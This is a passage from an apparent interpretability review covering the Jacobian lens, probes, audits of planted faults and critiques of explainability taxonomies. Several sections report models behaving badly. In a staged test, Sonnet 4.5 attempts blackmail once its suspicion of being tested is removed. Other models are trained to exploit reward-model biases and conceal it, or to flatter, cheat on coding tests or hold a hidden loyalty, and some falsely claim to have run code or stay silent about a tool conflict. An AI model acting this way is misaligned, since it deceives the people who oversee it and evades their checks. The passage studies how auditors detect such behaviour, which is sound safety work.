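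Averaging over prompts matters because the model may use "spider" for a specific purpose in a single prompt, such as working out a number of legs. The average captures the model's general tendency to output "spider" when the activation contains the corresponding direction.

### Spiders, ants and unspoken suspicions

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

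Swapping the middle step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer directly, which suggests that the model works out the animal first. This is evidence against the possibility that the swap worked because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8".

The lens can read only a small part of an activation. When Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors by another method, the lens directions accounted for only 6% to 7% of their variance. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. They compare the readable part to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available across the brain, but take no position on whether the model has experiences.

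An investigator can also use the lens to find hypotheses to test. In a staged scenario that tempts a model to blackmail an executive, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens's output while Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the prompt. Removing the directions for such words cut the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested from 71% to 3%, and raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

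This suggests that suspicion was one of the reasons for the good behaviour. But removing those directions may instead have changed the behaviour by stopping the model from writing words such as "fake" in its reasoning, since what a model writes affects what it does next.

The lens can identify only concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model.

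### Replications and replies

In a public review requested by Anthropic, an outside researcher found the swapping experiments convincing. The reviewer considered the lens useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour but less useful for confirming them. A small team repeated several of the main results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to compute the average.

An attempt to use the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 failed. The test measured how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens each ranked the token the model was about to predict. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

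The GPT-2 result is less damaging than it sounds, because Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token. They designed it to find intermediate steps, and it beat the logit lens at that on all six of their sets of prompts. The GPT-2 test didn't look for intermediate steps. However, the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the following five tokens, which is harder to explain because its average includes effects on later positions. GPT-2 is small and the logit lens works unusually well on it, so the result may not apply to larger models.

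In another test, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found that the Jacobian lens did modestly better than the logit lens, detecting suppressed words on 25 prompts rather than 21 in the middle layers of Minerva-7B.

### The cost of a lens

Computing $J_\ell$ takes one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream for each prompt. Developers do this only once per model, and on Sonnet 4.5 a Jacobian lens computed from ten prompts was enough to outperform the other lenses.

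Reading every word at every token is more expensive. A transformer with $L$ layers of $d$ dimensions needs about $12Ld^2$ multiplications per token. Reading one layer with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens needs $d^2 + dV$, so the extra cost is

$$\frac{d + V}{12Ld}$$

In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, 1,024 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, reading one layer takes 17% as much computation as running the model, so reading all the layers would take about four times as much.

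A watch list takes much less computation. The developer can combine $W_U$ and $J_\ell$ in advance and keep only the directions for the chosen words. Watching 1,000 words at five layers adds less than 2% to the computation. In measurements on GPT-2 medium, even a list of 100 words slowed generation by about 1.2%, because starting each extra calculation takes time. But a watch list can't reveal a word that nobody thought to include, so it loses the lens's main advantage over probes.

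### Readable but unused

An accurate probe doesn't prove that the model uses the property, and sometimes the probe has simply learned the labels. Barez and colleagues recommend control tasks, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and calculate

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random}}$$

If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones, its selectivity is only five points, and the 95% is weak evidence of what the model represents.

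This is a serious risk with small datasets. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes probes trained on 48 prompts, whose activations had up to thousands of dimensions. With so few examples and so many dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups, so the experiment included comparison probes for unrelated topics, such as food and technology.

Control tests with random labels don't rule out every shortcut a probe might use. A probe that seems to predict whether an answer will be correct may only be detecting easy questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that part of one probe's apparent success on Qwen3 1.7B largely disappeared when the probe was compared with a predictor based on features of the prompt.

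A model may clearly represent information that it doesn't use for a particular task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The swap changed the model's answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens showed "Spanish" in both cases, so only the swap revealed that the first task relied on this representation and the second did not.

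Researchers can test a probe's direction in a similar way by removing it from the activation:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

With $h = (3, 1)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, the result is $\tilde h = (1, -1)$. Since $w \cdot \tilde h = 0$, the probe can no longer detect the property. If the model's behaviour changes, it probably used something along that direction, though the removal may also have damaged other concepts. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may have another copy of the information elsewhere.

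A direction can be used to detect a behaviour without passing this test, because it only has to predict the behaviour. It does have to pass if removing it is meant to fix the behaviour. If the model doesn't use the direction, removing it will stop the detector from firing but leave the fault in place.

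## Which methods find planted faults

When researchers plant a fault, they can tell a correct explanation from a merely plausible one, as they did with attribution maps of classifiers trained on misleading backgrounds. They can also compare very different methods by counting how often each one helps someone find the fault.

The comparison also needs a baseline, because some planted faults are easy to find by trying inputs and looking at the network's outputs. A tool should be judged only on what it adds to this.

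### Trojans in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet. They altered or relabelled a small share of the training images and trained the network for two more epochs. Its accuracy on normal photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

| Type of trojan | Trigger | Example | How often it worked |
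|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | Smiley emoji → "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | A texture applied to the whole photograph | Elephant skin → "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An ordinary object in the photograph | Fork → "cicada" | 31–43% |

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 input attribution methods on the patches. The test was easier than real debugging because the methods received images that already contained the trigger, which a developer looking for an unknown fault wouldn't have. They scored each method by the correlation between its attribution map and a mask that marked the patch. For comparison, they also scored an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

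Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the change in output, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including plain gradients and LIME, did modestly better than the edge detector on average, but integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did not.

The scoring may somewhat underrate the maps. A patch covers about 8% of the image, and the network might recognise the emoji by its eyes alone. A map that marked only a quarter of the patch would have a correlation of just 0.48 with the whole patch, even if that quarter was all the network used. But this doesn't explain why so many methods did no better than an edge detector, which was scored the same way.

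Casper and colleagues then tested nine feature-synthesis methods, which generate or select images that push the network towards a chosen class. These methods don't need an image with the trigger, but the user has to know which class the trojan produces. The researchers showed the results to 1,000 people. Each method had its own group of 100, and another group saw the output of all nine. Each person tried to pick the right trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

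No single method helped people succeed more than half the time on average. Feature visualisation with adjustable waves, the approach used in the InceptionV1 studies, was among the worst. Visualising internal neurons worked less well than visualising the output for the affected class, perhaps because several neurons together represent a trigger and many of them also respond to irrelevant features.

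Two of the best methods used an image generator to make patches that fool the classifier. Another, SNAFUE, started with such patches and searched a collection of real images for ones that produced similar activations. People who saw the output of all nine methods did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. No method worked for the style trojans.

Casper and colleagues conclude that feature synthesis achieves more than attribution while using less information. This is plausible, but the two groups of methods were scored differently, attribution by correlation and feature synthesis by people's guesses. Those people also chose from a list of eight possible triggers, which a real developer wouldn't have.

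### A language model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams to work out what was wrong with a language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how a version of this model was trained to have its fault. The training began with invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

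Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, report an exercise in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. The successful teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts meant to trick the model into revealing its objective. The exercise shows that greater access helped, but not how much of the benefit came from the weights rather than the training data.

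A later study replaced the human teams with AI agents, which made the audit repeatable. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but not with one trained without those documents. The autoencoder may have helped mainly by letting the agents search the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave agents a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and a sparse autoencoder, neither trained on the invented documents. To succeed, an agent had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Agents that could only talk to the model and read the NLA's text sometimes succeeded. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found text that described this as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder revealed individual habits,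 such as the chocolate, but didn't reliably help agents find the cause.

NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data. They didn't help agents that could search only the data from the first stage. Those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

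Caution is warranted because the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so some knowledge of the documents may have come from the NLA itself. The researchers also changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The change was reasonable, since the old rule had undervalued such evidence, but it may have favoured NLAs over data searches.

### AuditBench

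A single altered model is a small sample. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 of them from Llama 3.3 70B to cover 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests and cheating on programming tests. They made four models per behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

The researchers planted a behaviour by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. To discourage confessions, they either trained the model to imitate answers with the confession removed or used KTO, a method that also penalises the original confession.

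An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if at least one guess was correct. The table gives overall success rates for some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Internal access | Success |
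|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results to the agent. A tool that has the target write the user's messages can expose the target's training data. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and when it had to write as the user, it invented people who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool and the helper, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it. None of the tools with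 internal access helped in this case.

The tools that used internal access did best on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the KTO-trained models, they lowered the rate by almost four percentage points. Activation oracles and a steering vector derived from confessions were the most useful. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little with any group of models.

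Sparse autoencoders did help in individual cases. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the tools with a helper raised it to 15.

### Useful evidence, unsuccessful agents

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which produced useful evidence when tested alone often failed to help the agent. One reason was that the agent didn't use them enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it.

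False leads also took time away from better ideas. When steered towards honesty, models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent then investigated it. On the models that were easiest to audit, adding the steering tool lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points.

The agent also had trouble turning evidence into a hypothesis. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder produced features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who already knew the answer would see the connection, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable agent might do better, so these scores partly reflect Haiku 4.5's ability.

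Results also depend on how well researchers built each tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced AuditBench's honesty steering with a version that used new training examples and applied the vector differently. On the models trained on documents, agents succeeded in 83% to 91% of runs with the new version, compared with 35% to 39% with the original and 42% to 44% without steering. The best tool without internal access did about as well as the new version on the same models. The test left out the harder models trained on conversations, but it shows that one poor result is weak evidence against a whole class of methods.

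### Rules with exact answers

Prompting often does well in these audits because the target's own output reveals the fault. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by varying how well models explained themselves. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named pieces of information. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them.

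Some copies also learned to explain their true rule, some learned to explain a false one, and the rest learned no explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and predicted the others. The table gives the agent's average accuracy as a percentage.

| Information added to the ten decisions | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
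|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when it explained itself truthfully. Otherwise, gradients and relevance patching, a more refined gradient method, worked best. These methods helped even more in identifying which pieces of information the rule used. For models without explanation training, relevance patching raised the agent's score from 61.6% to 78.4% on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrongly included items.

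Zhong and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores came from whether an item belonged to the rule. This accounted for 56% of the variation for relevance patching and 2% for the logit lens. For the lens, 47% of the variation came from which item was being scored. Its scores mostly reflected that an item, such as a car's colour, appeared in the model's input, not whether that item affected the decision.

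Attribution did much better here than on the trojans, probably because ten labelled items are far easier to interpret than thousands of pixels. But the gains are modest. A simple program that tested possible rules on the ten decisions, with no access to the model's internals, scored 77.1% for models without explanation training, though it had the advantage of being given the form of the rule.

The sparse autoencoders and the transcoders for circuit tracing came ready-made from Gemma Scope. Nobody had retrained them on the altered models, so their dictionaries may have lacked features for the planted rules. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using ready-made dictionaries on altered models than against the methods themselves.

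### How far planted faults resemble natural ones

One argument for testing methods on planted faults is that the test is easy. Trojans tend to create unusually strong links between trigger and answer. Zhong and colleagues argue that a method that fails on simple planted rules is unlikely to succeed in a real audit, which would make failures on this test more informative than successes.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found good evidence that common ways of planting a behaviour make it too easy to read. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, but the results of activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens still varied widely with the training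 method.

In one of the more realistic versions, the researchers mixed the habit into the original training data instead of adding it afterwards. These models were often among the hardest to interpret. The researchers also trained a different base model to learn each habit from an altered model's answers. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% in the models trained on answers. The researchers suggest that artificial training data leave stylistic traces that the second model doesn't inherit.

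Tools also tended to do better when they could compare the altered model with its original, but a developer auditing a new model often has no fault-free version to compare it with.

Planting a fault can also make a method look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of the Pando models and found that training had damaged their general conversation and written reasoning. The researchers planted the same rules again with a gentler method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is a correlation, but some of the logit lens's failures may have come from the damage, which weakens the argument that planted faults are always an easy test.

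Researchers can also set up circumstances that may lead to a fault instead of planting the fault itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3 8B clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. In both experiments the researchers knew which answer was false without having trained the model to misbehave, but they didn't know for certain what had happened inside it.

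Some methods have also found faults that nobody planted. SNAFUE found that pasting a picture of a cat onto an envelope could make a classifier answer "carton". Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested a way to detect behaviours that a model rarely shows. They train a small, random share $p$ of the adjustable weights on examples of a suspected behaviour and calculate

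$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour score after training a share } p}{\text{behaviour score after training all of them}}$$

A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer weights to express it openly, so its $R$ should be higher. The method separated seven of AuditBench's smaller models from the original Qwen3 14B. It also worked on Qwen3.6 35B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of the weights, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

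An earlier search through many prompts had found the false reports about code but neither of the other two behaviours. Those two are probably absent, but this isn't certain, so the answer key is less reliable than it would be for a planted fault. The auditor also has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

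### Choosing by what is already known

These experiments don't produce a single ranking, partly because they gave users different clues. For a language model, the results favour starting with many varied prompts, which need no access to the model's internals. After that, the choice of method depends on what the developer already knows.

| Class | What the user needs first | What the comparisons imply |
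|---|---|---|
| Data-flow graphs and training checks | A program or training run | Not tested here; a run that teaches a bad behaviour can be numerically healthy |
| Input attribution | An input that shows the fault | Most useful when inputs are few and have clear meanings; maps of images need a simple baseline |
| Feature visualisation and synthesis | The affected class | Can suggest objects or patches as triggers; using several methods may help |
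| Named concepts | A suspected concept | Not tested here; suited to checking a suspicion |
| Sparse autoencoders | A dictionary that covers the fault | Can provide a lead, but no reliable gain over prompting |
| Attribution graphs | An example of the behaviour | No gain in finding planted rules; can help to check an explanation |
| Natural language autoencoders | A trained autoencoder for the model | Promising for finding causes, but the main audit covered only one planted objective |
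| Probes and lenses | Labelled examples for a probe, none for a lens | Probes not tested here; results for lenses depend on how researchers planted the fault |

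## How published taxonomies classify these cases

A developer choosing a method could also consult one of the dozens of published taxonomies. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 50 surveys and found that even the detailed ones each covered properties the others left out.

The nine cases are a reasonable test of published taxonomies. A good taxonomy should have a place for each case and group methods used to answer the same question.

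### Five schemes

Hohman and colleagues describe each visual tool by answering six questions. With TensorFlow's graph visualiser, for example, model developers (who) debug a program (why) by viewing its computational graph (what) as a node-link diagram (how) during training (when). The sixth question, "where", concerns the application area or publication venue, so it does little to distinguish methods.

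*Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) divides methods into three classes. Visualisation methods highlight the parts of an input that strongly influence the output, distillation trains a simpler model to imitate the network, and intrinsic methods build the explanation into the network. An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, has "attribution" in place of "visualisation" and the narrower "rule extraction" in place of "distillation".

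*Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) sorts more than 200 papers by whether the explanation consists of numbers, rules, text, pictures or a mixture. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) covers more than 300 works and sorts methods by whether they explain a network's weights, neurons, subnetworks or representations. Barez and colleagues compare four families of methods: behavioural tests, input attribution, concept-based methods and mechanistic methods.

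The table lists the schemes by date. Entries in italics apply a scheme's definitions to a method that the survey doesn't classify, often because the method is newer than the survey.

| Case | Way of displaying (2018) | Approach (2020) | Output format (2021) | Part of the network (2022) | Family (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow's visualiser and debugger | Node-link diagram | *Outside* | Visual | *Outside* | *Outside* |
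| Cockpit and TrainCheck | *Line chart; TrainCheck outside* | *Outside* | *Visual; textual for TrainCheck* | *Outside* | *Outside* |
| Feature visualisation | Attribution and feature visualisation | Visualisation | Visual | Neurons | *Mechanistic* |
| Input attribution | Attribution and feature visualisation | Visualisation or distillation | Visual, numerical or mixed | Outside | Attribution |
| TCAV and concept bottlenecks | *Outside* | *TCAV outside; bottlenecks intrinsic* | Numerical for TCAV; *same for bottlenecks* | Representations | Concept-based |
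| Sparse autoencoders | *Outside* | *Outside* | *Mixed* | *Representations* | Mechanistic |
| Attribution graphs | *Node-link diagram* | *Distillation* | *Visual* | *Subnetworks* | Mechanistic |
| Natural language autoencoders | *Outside* | *Outside* | *Textual* | *Representations* | Mechanistic |
| Probes and the Jacobian lens | *Outside* | *Outside* | Numerical for probes; *mixed for the lens* | Representations | Concept-based for probes; mechanistic for the lens |

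Three of the five schemes have no category for tools that check a program or a training run. Ras and colleagues count insight into training as one of the two purposes of an explanation, but their three classes all concern how a network turns inputs into outputs. Someone who relied on these schemes to investigate a fault like the one in BLOOM would not find the kind of tool that detects it.

Räuker and colleagues' scheme fits newer methods best because it sorts methods by the part of the network they examine, and any method that looks inside a network has to examine some part of it. But it puts four of the nine cases under "representations", which groups probes that produce a single number with methods that produce several paragraphs of English.

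Input attribution methods are the most scattered across categories. Ras and colleagues put integrated gradients under visualisation but LIME and SHAP under distillation, because those two fit a simple model to the network's behaviour. The methods do work differently, but a user would use all three to answer the same question.

Vilone and Longo classify the output of integrated gradients as visual, SHAP as numerical and LIME as mixed. These labels depend too much on the data. When engineers applied integrated gradients and SHAP to the simulated chemical plant, both methods produced one number per measurement, and SHAP values for a photograph can be displayed as a heat map.

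Barez and colleagues' scheme is less clear about probes. Their comparison of families gives probes as an example of concept-based methods, but the survey also discusses probing under a separate heading and calls probes one of the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability. They require mechanistic analysis to examine the model's internals and support causal claims through interventions. By these criteria, a sparse autoencoder counts as mechanistic only after someone steers or ablates a feature, but the comparison lists sparse autoencoders as mechanistic without this condition.

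### Søgaard's critique

Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, examined ten taxonomies and judged every one of them redundant, incomplete or inconsistent.

A classification scheme is redundant if a method's position on one axis determines its position on another. For example, some schemes separate model-agnostic methods, which don't use a model's internals, from model-specific ones, and also separate post hoc methods from intrinsic ones. Every model-agnostic method is post hoc, because an intrinsic method has to change the model.

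Das and others divide methods into gradient-based and perturbation-based, which is incomplete because some methods are neither. Kotonya and Toni have one class for explanations based on attention and another for those in the form of rules. This is inconsistent because the first class is defined by a part of the model and the second by a form of output, so rules derived from attention weights belong in both.

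Six methods appeared in more than one of the surveys, and the surveys classified four of them differently. Most surveys classified LIME as local, for instance, but one classified it as both local and global.

Some apparent inconsistencies in published taxonomies arise because a method has more than one use. LIME explains one prediction at a time, but the paper that introduced it also shows how to combine many explanations into an overview of the model. A survey that lists LIME as both local and global is therefore not necessarily mistaken.

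A new method may also remove a redundancy. Søgaard challenges readers to name an intrinsic method based on gradients. Räuker and colleagues cite research that arguably qualifies, which constrains a network's input gradients during training, mainly to make the network more robust.

Søgaard's best point is that "post hoc" means after inference for a local method but after training for a global one. Integrated gradients, for example, is a local method that runs once the network has processed a photograph. A taxonomy that combines "post hoc or intrinsic" with "local or global" therefore uses one term for two properties, which correspond to the two clocks described at the start.

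Even sorting methods by whether they are applied during or after the model's training doesn't always divide them cleanly. Someone could train a probe during the model's last training epoch, and TracIn collects gradients from the whole run. Søgaard concludes that taxonomies should drop the distinction. It seems better to keep it and state what the timing is measured against, because otherwise nothing separates a concept bottleneck, which constrains the model, from a probe added later.

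### A grid with four cells

Søgaard proposes two axes instead. A method is global if it includes an inductive step, which fits some parameters $v$ by minimising an objective over the model and a sample of data. For a probe, the objective has the form

$$\min_v \sum_{x} \ell\big(v(h(x)),\, y(x)\big)$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$ and $y(x)$ is the label. A method with no inductive step is local. On the other axis, a method is backward if it sends gradients or similar scores back through the network, and forward if it doesn't.

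The grid below applies these definitions to the cases. It leaves out the TensorFlow tools, Cockpit, and TrainCheck, which aren't meant to explain a finished model.

| | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| **Local: nothing fitted** | Occlusion, logit lens | Gradients, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients |
| **Global: something fitted** | LIME, concept bottlenecks, sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, probes | TCAV, attribution graphs, Jacobian lens |

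The Jacobian lens is in the global row because it averages derivatives over 1,000 prompts, and an average is the value that minimises the squared distance to the data. Feature visualisation is clearly backward but otherwise harder to place, because it fits the pixels of an image by optimisation yet needs no sample of data.

Søgaard's placements don't always follow from the definitions. Søgaard lists TCAV and influence functions as forward methods, although TCAV needs the gradient of the class score and the formula for influence functions multiplies two gradients. LIME is listed as local, although it fits a linear model and Søgaard gives linear approximation as an example of an inductive step. LIME needs only one real input and creates the rest of its sample by altering that input, which could justify the local label, but the formal definition doesn't include this exception.

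The larger problem is that the "global" label no longer reflects what most people want to know. A natural language autoencoder describes one activation and an attribution graph explains one answer, but this grid classifies both as global because researchers had to train something first. Most methods from the last few years are in the bottom row.

Søgaard argues that global methods can at best be approximately faithful, and only on data similar to their training sample, because a fitted component may work badly on other data. This fits the audit in which a sparse autoencoder helped agents only if its training data included the invented documents.

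Søgaard also argues that local methods can't be unfaithful, because they only read off quantities from the network, although people may misinterpret those quantities. This follows from Søgaard's definition of faithfulness, but it doesn't keep users from drawing wrong conclusions. For example, maps from guided backpropagation hardly depend on the upper layers' weights, so a user who read such a map as showing what the network had learned would be wrong, whether the method or the interpretation is at fault.

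### Three hard placements

**TCAV** tests each photograph locally, but its score combines the results for all the zebra photographs. Calling TCAV "global" is reasonable as long as the label refers to this score, which is global only for zebras.

Whether TCAV is a forward or backward method also depends on the step. It needs only forward passes to find the concept vector, which shows that the network's activations distinguish striped objects from others. It needs a backward pass to test whether the zebra score is sensitive to the direction of that vector. These are different claims, and a single label for the whole method obscures the difference.

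Vilone and Longo define post hoc methods as those that leave a trained model unchanged and explain it at test time. An ordinary probe that runs live on a finished model fits this definition, even if it can stop an answer mid-sentence. The version that adds LoRA doesn't fit, because LoRA alters the model.

For a probe, it is best to record both times, "after training" and "during the answer." The first is a reminder that the developer should check the probe again whenever the model changes, and the second limits how much computation each reading can take.

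**Integrated gradients in an attribution graph.** The formula for integrated gradients works just as well if feature activations take the place of pixels. With a baseline of zero, the attribution of a target feature's input $h_t$ to a source feature with activation $a_s$ is

$$a_s \int_0^1 \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial a_s} \, d\alpha$$

In the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the fixed attention patterns make $h_t$ a linear function of the source features. The derivative is therefore the constant weight $w_{s \to t}$, and multiplying it by $a_s$ gives the edge formula, $a_s \, w_{s \to t}$. The edge from "Texas" in the earlier example is 2 by either method.

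The same calculation is input attribution when it scores pixels and part of a mechanistic method when it scores internal features. Räuker and colleagues exclude input attribution from their survey but include gradient-based attribution to internal neurons. Barez and colleagues accept that attribution applied to internal representations begins to overlap with mechanistic methods.

The change of variables also makes the baseline easier to justify. Most sparse features are inactive on any given token, so zero is their ordinary value, whereas an all-black photograph is unusual. The causal evidence came from experiments such as replacing the Texas features with those for California, and including the formula in a graph doesn't make it stronger causal evidence.

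Gradient-based attribution to internal features is also a counterexample to another of Søgaard's observations, that only forward methods can analyse single inputs layer by layer. Søgaard presents this as an empirical pattern, not a theorem.

### What a scheme is for

One could defend the older schemes by arguing that a taxonomy only has to serve its users. Schwalbe and Finzel note that many taxonomies only provide the chapter structure for a survey, and a chapter structure can be useful without being logically perfect. Räuker and colleagues accept that their scheme separates some related methods. They sort by part of the network first because they think engineers usually care more about how a technique operates on a network than when.

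Different users also need different distinctions. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* describes six kinds of user: engineers who design networks, developers who build them into products, owners of those products, end users, people whose data the system processes, and other stakeholders such as regulators. A pedestrian filmed by a self-driving car belongs to the fifth group. An engineer may want to know how a setting affects performance, while the pedestrian is more likely to care about the ethical consequences of the car's actions.

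The EU's data protection regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the role some high-risk systems played in a decision about a person. A company preparing such explanations could reasonably sort methods only by scope and output format, because a rejected loan applicant doesn't need to know whether a method uses a backward pass.

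Pathologists, by contrast, worry about the price of the expert labels that TCAV and concept bottlenecks need. None of the five schemes has a category for this cost, so a hospital would probably do better with its own short list.

This defence works against the charges of redundancy and incompleteness but not inconsistency, because an ambiguous label can mislead the users it is meant to serve. For example, a hospital that wants to stop a doubtful report before a doctor reads it might rule out probes because a survey labels them "post hoc", even though they can run while the model is writing the report.

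### Access, cost, users and claims

A method's practical properties often matter more than its class to someone choosing between methods. The table separates TCAV from concept bottlenecks because they have very different requirements.

| Case | Access needed | Main cost | Likely user | What the output supports by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow's visualiser and debugger | The program | A slower run while recording values | Developer | An exact record of operations and values |
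| Cockpit and TrainCheck | The training process | Some slowdown; time spent on false alarms | Training engineer | Something departs from what is normal |
| Feature visualisation | Weights | Thousands of steps per image | Researcher | An idea about what a unit responds to |
| Input attribution | Outputs alone for LIME, SHAP and occlusion; otherwise gradients | From one backward pass to many runs | Developer or domain expert | An estimate of which input features mattered |
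| TCAV | Activations and gradients | Example images; many repeated runs | Domain expert | The output is sensitive to a direction associated with the concept |
| Concept bottlenecks | Control over training | Concept labels for the training data | Domain expert | What the model predicts from given concept values |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations | Training the dictionary; checking labels | Researcher or auditor | Features worth testing |
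| Attribution graphs | Weights and activations | Training transcoders; an hour or two of reading per prompt | Researcher | A causal hypothesis about one output |
| Natural language autoencoders | Activations, and a copy of the model to adapt | Long training; about 500 tokens of text per activation | Auditor | Themes worth checking |
| Probes and the Jacobian lens | Activations, as the model runs | Labels for a probe; one set of backward passes for a lens | Monitoring team | Information that can be decoded |

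A customer who can only send inputs to a company's model and read its outputs is limited to ordinary prompting and methods such as LIME, SHAP and occlusion. The other methods in the table need the company's cooperation or a model with public weights.

An intervention can turn a description from almost any row into a tested causal claim, so the last column isn't a fixed ranking. It matters most when the claim is that something is missing. Barez and colleagues argue that verifying the absence of a capability requires mechanistic methods, because behavioural tests can only confirm that one is present.

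These taxonomies are right about the limits of behavioural tests, but current mechanistic methods have a similar limit. Even the largest feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet seemed to lack features for many of the London boroughs that the model could name. An auditor who finds no feature for a dangerous skill therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the skill, and no other method in the table can establish its absence either.
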